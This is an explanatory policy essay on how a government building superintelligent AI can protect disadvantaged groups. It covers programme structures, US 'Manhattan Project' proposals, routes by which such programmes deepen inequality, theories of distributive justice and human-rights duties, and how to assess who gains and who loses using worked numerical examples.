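# How a state can protect disadvantaged groups when it builds superintelligent AI

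## State AI programmes and the ways they can deepen inequality

Nobody has built superintelligence, which is AI that greatly outperforms humans across almost all intellectual work. But governments fund, host and buy the most capable existing AI systems, and since 2024 some advisers in the United States have urged their government to build superintelligence, on the model of the Manhattan Project. A project that large would shift a great deal of money and power, and people who have little of either could easily end up with less. Whether they do depends on choices that a government makes mostly at the start: who owns the system, who may use it, where the buildings go and who can overrule the people in charge.

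The term "state programme" covers any effort to develop highly capable AI that a government runs, contracts out, pays for, hosts or part-owns.

### Why these systems take so much money, hardware and skill

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful intellectual tasks that people can do. Developers hope to reach both by extending the process that produces today's models. They feed a model text and other data while a computer repeatedly adjusts a huge set of numbers, called the model weights, to make the model's predictions slightly better. The finished weights are in effect the model, so anyone who has them and enough compute (computer chips and processing time) can run it.

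Much of the money goes on compute. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites forecasts that by 2030 developers could train models with 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Running that many chips requires a very large building and power supply. *America’s Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a secure national project whose data centre would draw a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. It adds that most of the advanced chips come from Taiwan, that Chinese factories make key data-centre components, and that moving this supply chain to America would take years.

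People who have trained a frontier model are also scarce, and a government can't produce more of them just by spending money. Harris and Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI advises on AI and national security, say that a large fraction of the researchers in the leading American labs are Chinese nationals, and they treat this as a security risk. A project that excluded those researchers would depend even more heavily on the few who remained.

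Model weights are also easier to steal than a reactor or a factory. Lab insiders told Harris and Harris that foreign states were regularly taking the weights of leading models. The insiders were anonymous, but Hastings-Woodhouse cites work by the research organisation RAND suggesting that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help. This is one of the better arguments for a state role, but the guards and clearances that keep out spies also keep out journalists, independent researchers and local residents who want to know how the programme is affecting them.

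### Forms of state involvement

A state can run an AI project itself, employing the researchers and holding the weights, as would happen if Congress nationalised the leading labs. It can also contract companies to do the work. For example, a defence ministry might pay a lab over ten years to reach a series of agreed capabilities. If the state instead gives companies funding or compute, they decide more for themselves what to build. In August 2025, South Korea chose five consortia to build national models and promised them a combined 200 billion won in support, including chips and data, as The Korea Times reported in *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). A state can also become a shareholder, for instance by taking a tenth of a company's shares in return for land and loans.

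A government can combine these forms, and a project's legal form may not show who controls it. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a US president might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the executive direct industry for national defence, to make companies accept government contracts and to steer the supply of chips. If the project took most of the compute, nobody outside it could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their shareholders, but the result would look much like nationalisation. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act allows this without the involvement of Congress or the courts.

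The form of a state AI programme matters to disadvantaged groups mainly through ownership and exit. A contract can leave the profits with the contractor even when taxpayers carried the risk. A grant gives the state some influence while the funding lasts. A state-run project in principle gives the public a legal claim on everything, but it also gives whoever runs the state control of the whole system.

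### From the "Manhattan Project" proposal to December 2026

People in Silicon Valley had talked about a Manhattan Project for AI for years before Washington did. Harris and Harris credit Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, with bringing the idea to a wide audience in June 2024. Five months later, it was the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to advise it on the security side of trade with China, asked for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", and this second condition describes superintelligence.

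The commissioners recommended that Congress give the executive broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also recommended that the defense secretary give AI equipment a "DX rating", the top priority in the system that moves defence orders ahead of a supplier's other customers. Neither step addresses who would get the benefits or bear the costs. All 12 commissioners approved the report, but they voted on its 32 recommendations together.

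In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). Gibbons thinks that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray, with one exception, which is discussed below in the argument about power. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and in April 2025 set out how a national superintelligence project might run.

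By December 2026 the US government had changed its vocabulary much more than its institutions. On 29 September President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The administration declares on its website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, that the country is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order gives the new term the old legal meaning of AI, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The term therefore covers even spam filters, and its use does not show that the government has taken up the commission's project.

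The Super Intelligence Force coordinates the government's dealings with companies, consumers and other groups, and is hardly a crash programme despite its name. It answers to the president and his chief of staff and has no budget or statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

The money in these state AI programmes goes to aims other than protecting disadvantaged groups. The Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's AI-for-science effort, aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). Its first-year cohort has 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). South Korea's consortia are building national models so that the country depends less on foreign ones. Their 200 billion won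 was worth roughly $145 million at the time, a small sum compared with the cost of a gigawatt data centre.

It is less clear whether China has a state project to build superintelligence. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that China deliberately spreads open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with the backing of state policy and capital. State backing for model makers does not establish that the state is trying to build superintelligence. Harris and Harris, who favour urgent American action, go further and infer that Chinese infrastructure plans worth around a quarter of a trillion dollars, adjusted for local prices, could be a first move towards a national superintelligence strategy.

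The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has since broadened its focus, and its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) includes a chapter on China's bid to control every layer of AI technology. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) highlights the report's proposals for security reviews of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses and new conditions on chip exports, but does not mention a government AGI project. The programmes that governments have openly begun are for science, national models and industrial support. None of those described here is a declared, funded attempt at superintelligence in the ordinary sense, although a secret one would leave little public trace. Anyone designing such a programme therefore still has time to set its terms.

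### Who starts from behind

Disadvantaged groups are people who start with less income, wealth, legal protection or political influence than others, including poor people abroad whom the programme affects. The groups overlap, but a measure that protects one can do nothing for another.

Low-paid workers live on wages and have few savings, so a lost job or a pay cut hurts them within weeks. People without capital are a wider group that includes some well-paid workers. A translator who earns a good salary but rents her flat and owns no shares would lose her income if AI took over translation, and she would have no claim on the profits. Disabled people may gain more than anyone from AI that reads, speaks or plans for them, but many rely on benefits and care that an agency can cut by mistake. Blind people may also be unable to use a system that nobody tested with a screen reader.

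Ethnic and linguistic minorities suffer when developers have little data about them, and they can lose every vote on whether to fix the problem. People who live near a data centre may have nothing else in common, and some are well off, but they are exposed to its noise and fumes however much the nation as a whole gains. People in poor countries have no vote in the state that runs the programme, and a national dividend would normally exclude them, even if the programme automates the call-centre work that their economies export.

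### Five routes to harm

The most familiar danger is that income moves from workers to owners of capital. A firm might have sales of 100, with 60 going to wages and 40 to its owners. It then buys AI that does half the work for a fee of 10, so wages fall to 30. If prices stay the same, owners of capital, including the AI supplier, receive the other 70. If competition forces the firm to pass the whole saving of 20 on to customers, sales fall to 80 and wages make up 37.5 per cent of sales, down from 60 per cent. When this happens across an economy, the labour share, which is the part of national income that people receive for work, falls, and inequality rises because a minority owns most capital.

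The Future of Life Institute's *AI’s Role in Reshaping Power Distribution* argues that AI may "shift value away from human labor and toward capital", but doesn't estimate how much. As AI approaches AGI, new kinds of work become less likely to make up for lost jobs, because AGI could do most of the new intellectual work too. This weakens the standard counterargument that cheaper goods and new kinds of work made up for the jobs earlier machines destroyed. Manual jobs might last longer, but displaced office workers would then compete for them and could push down the pay of people who already earn little. A state programme can add to the unfairness by funding development with taxes and letting contractors keep the returns.

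Unequal access to AI can divide people even if nobody loses a job. Compute is scarce and is usually rationed by price. A company or family that can afford the best system gets better legal advice, better teaching and faster research, and can spend the gains on more access. State control may also give priority to the armed forces and cleared contractors. If the state's project had a DX rating, for example, suppliers would have to fill its chip orders before a hospital's.

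Harris and Harris see the problem and call for an economic "offramp", a path by which the project's capabilities eventually reach ordinary Americans without endangering security. That could mean a long wait, and the plan leaves out people in other countries. South Korea's consortia have instead proposed open-source terms that let other companies use their models commercially. This helps firms with computers and engineers first, because a poor household can't do much with free model weights.

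A data centre burdens the people who live near it before it brings them any benefit. A developer in a hurry looks for cheap land, available power and quick permits. Land is often cheap where people are poor, and poor places can seldom pay for lawyers and engineers to contest a plan or negotiate its terms. Construction brings traffic, and the data centre uses a lot of electricity, draws on local water and may need generators, while the model serves users everywhere. If the utility spreads the cost of new lines over all its customers, poor households pay a larger share of their income than rich ones. Some towns do gain taxes and building jobs, which a flat ban on building in poor areas would deny them. Much depends on whether residents can bargain before the decision is made, and a faster process gives them less time to do so. The White House counts faster federal permitting for data centres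 among its achievements, and Harris and Harris think construction may have to start within months.

The state can also harm people by using AI to make decisions about them. Suppose an agency checks a million benefit claims, of which 1 per cent are fraudulent. Its system catches 90 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest claimants. It will flag 9,000 fraudsters and 49,500 honest people, so about 85 per cent of those flagged are innocent. Even if the false-alarm rate were ten times lower, more than a third of those flagged would be innocent.

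AI systems that decide claims for state support assess poor people more often, because poor people apply for more of it. A stopped payment also does more damage to someone without savings. If a system's errors fall more heavily on one group, it has a disparate impact even though it applies the same rule to everyone. More capable AI should make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to correct, because an official who has seen the system be right many times will hesitate to side with the claimant.

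The last route, in which the state comes to depend less on its citizens' work, is the most speculative and the hardest to undo. Rulers need people to staff offices, fight and earn taxable incomes. Even poor citizens therefore have some leverage, because they can strike, refuse orders or stop cooperating. That leverage shrinks if AI does the administrative and military work and the state draws its revenue from the AI industry. Elections and courts may continue, but the officials who would have refused an unlawful order would be gone. People whose influence came from their numbers and labour would lose the most, since the rich could still buy influence, and they would also lose the means to resist every other harm on this list. Political scientists have made a similar argument about states that depend on oil revenue. This risk also complicates the popular remedy of a public stake in AI companies,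 because that stake gives the state income that doesn't depend on anybody's wages.

Private development can also place enormous responsibility in one person's hands. Gibbons accepts the nuclear analogy on this one point, and sees the same danger in a president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons and in the power of AI company heads to release models. A state project overseen by a real legislature could be an improvement. But Harris and Harris, who want America to be ready for such a project, warn that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this".

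### The order of the decisions

Under time pressure, a state will leave the question of who gains and who loses until last. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, and Harris and Harris expect that a government would suddenly recognise the need for a national project. Hastings-Woodhouse advises such a project to plan from the beginning for the world after AGI. Her concern is catastrophe, and none of her seven safety features deals with how gains and losses are distributed, but her advice applies to that question too.

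The designer of a state AI programme has to begin by deciding what the state owes and to whom, since "the national interest" is compatible with almost any distribution. The designer can then assess which groups would gain or lose, and by how much. This distributional assessment has to come before the government commits money, while the findings can still change the plan. Next the designer decides how many projects there will be and who can overrule them, and then what the technical experts may settle by themselves. It makes sense to choose sites only after that, because residents need somebody with authority to bargain with. The designer then sets the terms of access, followed by rules for the agencies that will use the system on the public. The last decision is how to split the returns, when people have some idea of their size, but the government must reserve its claim in the first contract,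 while the companies still need its money.

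## Decide what the state owes, and to whom

A state AI programme could double a country's average income without helping its poorest residents. In a country of 100 people, for example, the ten poorest might live on $9,000 a year each and the other 90 on $49,000, for an average of $45,000. If the programme raises the income of the 90 to $99,000 each and leaves the ten at $9,000, with prices unchanged, the average doubles to $90,000. People with different views about justice will disagree about whether this programme succeeded, and some will want to know more before they answer.

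### Reasons that hold across political views

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn tried to work out what superintelligence changes for everyone, without first choosing a theory of justice. Suppose someone now gives economic equality a weight of X among the aims of government. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn look for a rule, f_Y(X), for the weight that person should give it in circumstances Y, the arrival of superintelligence. The rule might add something to X, in which case a libertarian and a socialist would still disagree about equality, but both would care about it more than before. Or it might change which kinds of inequality matter. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives every political starting point a direction in which to move.

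The arrows are useful only if they form a pattern. If superintelligence had unrelated implications for every ideology, f would be just a lookup table, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. The approach suits a government whose supporters will never agree on X. But it can't determine how much the state owes in total, because someone who starts with X near zero may still end up near zero.

One of their recommendations is based on risk. They give the example of a little girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence might cause human extinction, she bears her share of that risk, so in fairness she should get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by somebody else's activity, even if the harm never happens.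 Courts usually award damages after the harm, which doesn't help if the victims are dead or the culprit can't pay.

They also warn that if inventors had to pay for the risks they spread but got nothing for the benefits, their incentives could be worse than if the law ignored both. The principle doesn't set the amount owed. If a programme had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing the girl, and the state valued a life at $5 million, it would owe her $5,000. If the state valued lives by local earnings, she would get far less than a Californian for the same risk. A government that adopts the principle should therefore use one value for everybody.

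Many voters will object that a state should look after its own citizens first. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes a common view that each state has strict duties to its own residents, but other capable actors inherit those duties when it fails. The paper gives five arguments that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They appeal to human rights, the good that sharing would do with relatively little sacrifice, the unfairness of letting birthplace decide people's prospects, humanity's joint work in building up knowledge, and injustice in the rules of the world economy. Birthplace affects even survival, since a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a rich country.

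Under all five arguments, a state may give its citizens more than foreigners, but it must give foreigners something. Comparing citizens to family doesn't defeat the argument from risk, since most people who put their family first still think it wrong to endanger a neighbour's child for profit. So a state owes people abroad at least something for the risk, and on many accounts it also owes them help in reaching a basic standard of living. Citizens can claim more because their taxes paid for the programme.

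### Insurance against ending up at the bottom

Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two ways in which superintelligence could change the distribution of wealth and power. Concentration means that income or influence becomes more unequal; in the extreme case, one owner has everything. It could come from a falling labour share, from automated policing that lets a regime rule without public support, or from a lead that nobody else can close. Permutation means that people's future rank depends less on their present rank. Skills and businesses could lose their value before people had time to switch, and even rich investors would struggle to protect themselves by diversifying, because many promising companies don't sell shares to the public.

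They infer that anyone who dislikes such upheavals should want continuity. Continuity would only partly serve disadvantaged groups, because it would keep the poor where they are, whereas a lottery that handed out everyone's wealth at random would raise their expected wealth. But people who want to help the poor usually want a smaller gap between rich and poor, and would be little satisfied if a few poor people changed places with a few rich ones. A state programme should guard against concentration and cushion individual falls, but it need not protect today's ranking for its own sake.

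Nobody knows for certain who will build superintelligence or when, so Bostrom and colleagues think it makes sense for most people to agree now to share the gains. An extra $10,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so most people would give up part of a possible fortune to avoid possible poverty, much as they insure their houses. The same seems true of power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none.

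Some survey evidence fits this. *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), a UK study, estimates that people would on average give up 0.9 points of their own life satisfaction, on a ten-point scale, to make everyone equally well off. It found no correlation between this aversion to inequality and people's politics. The scenarios were hypothetical, so the answers are better evidence of people's values than of what they would vote to pay.

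The insurance argument for sharing gains weakens as it becomes clearer who will win. A shareholder in a lab that is clearly ahead has little reason to pool her gains with everyone else's, so the state has to write the sharing rule while the winners are still uncertain.

### The $6 quadrillion economy, and whether to wait for it

The world cannot yet afford to pay everyone $40,000 a year, but Bostrom and colleagues calculated how large the economy would have to be for the payments to take only 5 per cent of output. For the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, the payments would total $304 trillion a year, so world output would have to be about $6 quadrillion. World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjustment for local prices. The economy would therefore have to grow to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, which takes about six doublings. Five per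 cent of 2017 output, at market exchange rates, would have paid each person only about $530.

How soon this could happen depends on the speed of growth. Over the past century, output per person doubled roughly every 35 years, and at that rate six doublings would take 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson thinks that after human-level machine intelligence, the economy could double every year or even every month. Six doublings would then take six years or six months, but no economy has grown that fast. The calculation also treats the world as a single taxpayer. If most of the growth happened in one country, its voters would have to agree to send a lot of money abroad.

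Bostrom and colleagues argue that in a world that rich, the main thing is to share more than nothing. Suppose a state could give everyone on Earth an excellent quality of life for 0.1 per cent of its GDP. Going from nothing to 0.1 per cent would then matter enormously, and going from 0.1 to 10 per cent might matter much less. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. It could come about if one extremely powerful actor cares at least slightly about other people, or if many actors with different values each keep some influence. The designer of a state programme has more control over how many people have influence than over the character of whoever ends up in charge.

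The same arithmetic supports the familiar objection that a state should grow first and redistribute later. A transfer that would be a heavy burden now would be trivial after six doublings, and if transfers slowed growth, they would delay the point at which nobody need be poor. This is a good argument against large payments from a programme that hasn't earned anything yet, but a much weaker one against setting people's entitlements in law now. Whoever holds the wealth later may have no reason to honour a vague promise, especially if they no longer need anybody's labour. And a worker who loses her home in the second year can't live on a dividend that arrives in the tenth. A government can let most payments wait for growth, as long as it makes the claim legally binding at the start and helps the people who lose out in the meantime.

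### Rawls's difference principle and a guaranteed minimum

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of what a society owes its poorest members in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* entry lists his principles in order of priority. First, everyone must have the same basic liberties, including political liberties that are worth as much to the poor as to the rich. Second, there must be fair equality of opportunity for the better positions. Third, under the difference principle, any remaining inequalities must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The order is strict, so a government may not restrict basic liberties to raise incomes, even those of the poorest.

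Rawls's difference principle concerns how much the poorest have, not how far they are behind others. If letting AI investors grow very rich is the only way to raise the income of the poorest, Rawls would allow it. But the poorest must do at least as well as they would under any workable alternative, so it isn't enough for them to be slightly better off than before. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, applies the principle to AGI that moves income from workers to the owners of capital, and argues for taxes on AGI, dividends or public ownership.

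Rawls defended his principles by asking what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents or beliefs. Because the veil is imaginary, his argument doesn't weaken as the real uncertainty about who will build superintelligence ends. He thought that people behind the veil would follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He accepted that this is usually a poor way to make decisions, but defended it for cases in which people can't estimate the odds, can live with what the cautious choice guarantees, and could not live with the worst results of the alternatives. The economist John Harsanyi replied that people who don't know the odds should treat every position as equally likely, and so choose the society with the highest average well-being.

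Theories of justice differ less once a society guarantees basic liberties, fair opportunities and a decent minimum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry explains that maximin is then no longer the rational rule, and that Rawls needed other arguments for the difference principle. That makes sufficiency, a more modest standard, look attractive. It requires the state to bring everyone up to a threshold, such as the income needed for a minimally decent life, and does not treat inequality above that threshold as a matter of justice.

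Officials can check whether people have reached a threshold more easily than they can prove that no other policy would have done more for the poor. But whoever sets the threshold also decides how much the state owes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that claims based on basic needs are "capped", meaning they end once people have met those needs. They also note that a decent life requires more in a technologically advanced age. If AI made excellent health care cheap, people could reasonably claim it as a basic right. The law should therefore let the threshold rise with average income or with what the technology makes possible, instead of fixing it in today's dollars.

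Investors and engineers may object that the system belongs to the people who built it. Libertarians, following Robert Nozick, hold that taxing justly acquired property to help the poor takes what belongs to someone else. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that builders deserve a return, even a larger one than other people get, but not the whole benefit. Nozick argued that people who passively benefit from a public good needn't pay for it, but AI developers actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it. It is also hard to explain how inventing something could oblige everyone else to accept the inventor's exclusive control of it.

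The libertarian objection is weaker still in a state programme. If a company signs a contract that reserves a share of the returns for the public, the state confiscates nothing when it collects that share. A consistent libertarian would object to taxing people for the programme in the first place. If the government went ahead anyway, she might well want it to repay the taxpayers.

The few people with the skill to build these systems can also demand very high pay. The difference principle allows the state to pay it if the work would otherwise not get done and the poorest would be worse off as a result. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought this asked too little of talented people. He accepted extra pay for unpleasant or dangerous work, but not for fulfilling work that pays well only because talented people use their scarcity to bargain. A government can't force researchers to share Cohen's ethics,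 but it doesn't have to treat their market pay as proof of what they deserve.

### Why plenty would not make shares unimportant

Inequality would still matter if everyone had plenty, though some people think otherwise. In the $6 quadrillion economy, output would average $800,000 a person, so someone living on the guaranteed $40,000 would have a twentieth of the average. If a thousand people took half of world output, each would receive about $3 trillion a year, or about 75 million times the guaranteed income. They could spend it on news media, lobbyists and land, and on control of the AI itself.

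For this reason, Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, argued in The Manila Times in 2026 that a basic income would not be enough. He proposed a "universal basic share", a limit on how much of the world's wealth any person or small group may hold. He fears that beyond some point concentrated wealth turns a democracy into an authoritarian state, and warns that even today's millionaires could end up in the underclass. He gives no figure for the limit, and it is hard to see how anyone could know it in advance.

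Rawls would also reduce a fortune that stopped poor people from winning office or getting a hearing, even if this cost the poor some income, because he puts political liberties first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply leaves out the economic power that wealth also brings, such as when one employer dominates a poor region. Elizabeth Anderson and Jonathan Wolff think justice is largely about people standing as equals, and worry that dwelling on some people's bad luck can undermine this. On their view, a programme that made displaced workers prove their helplessness to an official every month would be unjust even if it paid them well.

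People value political participation partly because it brings in information and makes rulers take different interests into account. Bostrom and colleagues raise the possibility that a superintelligent system could do both better than voters can, in which case voting might only make outcomes worse. This assumes that the system gives everyone's interests their due. Groups that governments have neglected in the past have the best reason to doubt that, and without a vote they would have no way to correct the system if it neglected them too.

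### What human-rights law already requires

Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives everyone the right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. The Covenant binds the states that have ratified it, including China and South Korea. The United States has signed but not ratified it, so Article 15 would not bind an American programme. Congress could, however, write the same duties into the programme's founding law.

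According to the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020), states may fully achieve the right to benefit from scientific progress over time, but they must act against discrimination immediately, including discrimination on grounds of poverty or disability. A government that puts growth first may therefore phase in a costly benefit, but it may not exclude poor or disabled people in the meantime. States should also give priority to innovations that serve people living in poverty, and make sure that these people can use them. Public research money should go first to the greatest needs in health, food and other essentials.

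The right includes a say over the direction of science as well as a share of its products, so it is close to the standard of equal political standing. The committee also wants the public to have access to state-funded research findings and data, which a secret programme would not allow. States may limit the right, but only by law, for the general welfare, and by the least restrictive means that would work. A government could probably justify withholding dangerous model weights on these terms, but it would find it much harder to justify hiding who gains and who loses from the programme.

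Article 15 also protects authors' moral and material interests, which companies might cite in response. The committee treats this protection as a human right of creators, distinct from most intellectual property rights. *The Complex Interplay Between Intellectual Property and the Right to Science* (Yu, 2025) examines the conflict between the two and draws on the committee's criticism of intellectual property rights.

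These duties are broad and the committee has no power to enforce its comments, so a government that wants firm rules will have to write them itself. The committee has also been slow to apply these duties to AI. Surasky (2025), in *The Unforgivable Silence of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, complains that its General Comment No. 27, on the environmental side of sustainable development, omits AI.

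### Where the verdicts part

In the invented country, a levy of $1,000 on each of the 90 better-off residents would give each of the ten poorest another $9,000, doubling their income. The levy would total 1 per cent of national income. The assessments below apply the standards to the current programme, which has no such levy.

| Standard | Verdict on the programme | What could change the verdict |
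|---|---|---|
| Average income | Success | Only a change in the average |
| Risk compensation | Failure: the ten share the risk and get nothing | Payment to them and to people abroad |
| Epsilon-magnanimity | Failure: a tiny share would transform their lives | The levy |
| Difference principle | Failure, if the levy is workable | Proof that no alternative would leave the ten better off |
| Sufficiency | Failure if the threshold is $15,000, success if it is $8,000 | A different threshold |
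| Equal political standing | Unclear: the others' income has gone from about 5 to 11 times that of the ten | Evidence on whether money buys power |
| Human-rights duties | Failure to share benefits; discrimination depends on why the ten missed out | Access for the ten, and priority for their needs |

If the levy doesn't harm growth, hardly anyone but a strict libertarian has a reason to oppose it. Average income stays the same, and a utilitarian would welcome the levy because $9,000 means more to the ten than $1,000 does to each of the others.

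The case is harder if the levy drives away investment. Suppose the 90 end up with $68,000 each instead of the $99,000 they would have had without it, while the ten still get $18,000. Someone who cares only about average income would now reject the levy. Under the difference principle, the state should keep it, because the ten are better off. Under sufficiency, the state should keep it if the threshold is $15,000, but has no duty to if the threshold is $8,000.

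Prioritarianism falls in between. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as adding up everyone's well-being but giving extra weight to the worst-off. Under the levy, the ten gain $90,000 in total and the other 90 lose $2.79 million. Using income as a rough stand-in for well-being, a prioritarian would keep the levy only if a dollar for the poorest counted more than 31 times as much as a dollar for the others. She would also prefer the original programme to none, whatever weight she chose, because it makes many people richer and nobody poorer.

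A government can therefore commit to a minimum and a small fixed share of the gains without first settling the philosophical debate. It has to choose between the standards when protecting the poorest would greatly reduce growth. To know whether it faces that choice, it needs an estimate of the levy's effect on growth.

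## Work out who gains and who loses before committing money

The distributional assessment should estimate how a levy would affect growth and show whom the programme would leave behind without one. The arithmetic is easy, but predicting how very capable AI will affect wages is much harder. Economists disagree about this, so the assessment has to show how the list of losers changes from one forecast to another.

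### How output can grow by half while most households gain nothing

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. An AI programme then raises output to 150, but the labour share falls from 60 to 40 per cent. Workers still receive 60 in total, while the owners' income rises from 40 to 90, so the owners receive the whole gain.

Suppose this economy has ten households, each earning 6 in wages, and two of them own all the capital. At first, the eight without capital have an income of 6 each and the two owners have 26 each. Afterwards, the eight still have 6 each, while the owners have 51. Average income has risen from 10 to 15, so a minister could truthfully announce 50 per cent growth. The eight may even be worse off if the owners bid up the price of housing.

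Total wages equal output multiplied by the labour share. If the labour share falls to 40 per cent, output has to reach 150 to keep wages at their starting level of 60. Wages would fall to 48 if output reached only 120, and rise to 80 if it reached 200. Neither a falling labour share nor rising output is therefore enough to show whether workers are getting richer or poorer.

The wage total can hide losers too. If AI replaces much of the work of five households, their pay might drop from 6 to 4 while pay for the other five rises from 6 to 8. Total wages would still be 60.

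### How to carry out the assessment

The assessor starts by choosing which groups to follow. These should be defined by legal categories such as race and disability, and also by whether people live on wages, benefits or capital. They should be about as specific as "customer-service staff under 30 with no savings", since a group like "workers" is too broad to be much use. The list should include people abroad whose jobs the programme may automate. It makes sense to ask the people concerned before settling the list, because they often know which distinctions matter.

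The assessor should next estimate what would happen without the programme and use that as the baseline. Today's economy is the wrong baseline because companies will go on building AI whether or not the state joins in. If translators' pay would fall by 30 per cent anyway, and by 40 per cent with the programme, the programme accounts for 10 percentage points of the fall, though the government may still want to help with the other 30. The assessor should also compare the plan with other versions, such as the same project with a public share of the profits, because applying Rawls's difference principle requires that comparison.

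The assessor then works through several futures. These invented ones all start from the economy above.

| Future | Output | Labour share | Total wages | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| AI stays a tool for workers | 120 | 60% | 72 | 48 |
| AI replaces workers but adds little output | 120 | 40% | 48 | 72 |
| AI replaces workers and adds a lot | 150 | 40% | 60 | 90 |
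| AI can do nearly all work | 600 | 10% | 60 | 540 |

It is better to report how each group does in each of these futures than to average across them. Nobody can attach reliable probabilities to the futures, and an average forecast would fit none of them.

For every future, the assessor names the losers and records how many there are, how much they lose, when, and how certain these estimates are. A legislature can act on a finding that 20,000 claims clerks in three towns would lose a third of their pay within four years, but it can't do much with a warning of "some transitional disruption". Under the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, which economists often use, a project passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The programme that raised output to 150 passes easily, even though the losers get no compensation. An assessor who uses this criterion should therefore report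 separately whether the losers will actually be compensated.

Officials who want a single total can give more weight to poorer people's gains. The 2022 edition of the UK Treasury's *Green Book*, its guide to appraising public spending, suggests a weight of (median income ÷ the person's income)^1.3. A pound then counts about 2.5 times as much for someone on half the median income. In the earlier example of a levy that slowed growth, the poorest had $9,000 and the others $99,000, so the formula would count a dollar for the poorest about 23 times as much as a dollar for the others. The levy would pass only with a weight above 31, so an official using the formula would reject it, while a follower of Rawls would keep it. The assessment should show the weights because they can decide the result.

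Each loss then needs a remedy with a budget, a start date and somebody responsible for it. Changing the plan is often cheaper than repairing the damage. Payments for lost income depend on how the state shares the returns. If a loss has no remedy, the assessor should tell the legislature before it decides. Finally, the government should choose the measurements and thresholds that will trigger a review before it spends the money, when nobody yet has a reason to move the thresholds.

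### Wages under AGI in economists' models

In every standard model of automation and growth, labour's share of income falls towards zero if automation goes far enough, according to Forethought's essay *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, which discusses objections to this result. The models disagree much more about wages.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI can do all valuable work given enough compute, and that compute keeps growing without limit. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, such as crafts or hospitality. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, so computers eventually do every kind of it, though people may still do some too. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes A × (Q + H). Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all human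 work, and A is the output per unit of compute. Workers together earn A × H, which stays the same however large Q becomes. The last row of the table uses A = 1, H = 60 and Q = 540.

Restrepo, who sits on the economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, also proves that total wages don't fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as much as before. In a competitive economy, their work outside the zone must be worth at least that much, since otherwise moving them into it would raise output. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needs land or energy, it has to compete with the AGI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of both, and that people own these resources just as they own their labour. But a tenant with no savings owns neither, so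 the reply doesn't cover the people who most need protection.

The worry has a precedent. The economist Paul Krugman recalls that David Ricardo changed his mind about the Industrial Revolution and concluded that machinery was reducing the demand for labour. Technology that does this can lower wages even as it raises GDP. Economists still argue about whether wages fell for this reason in Ricardo's Britain, partly because the data are poor.

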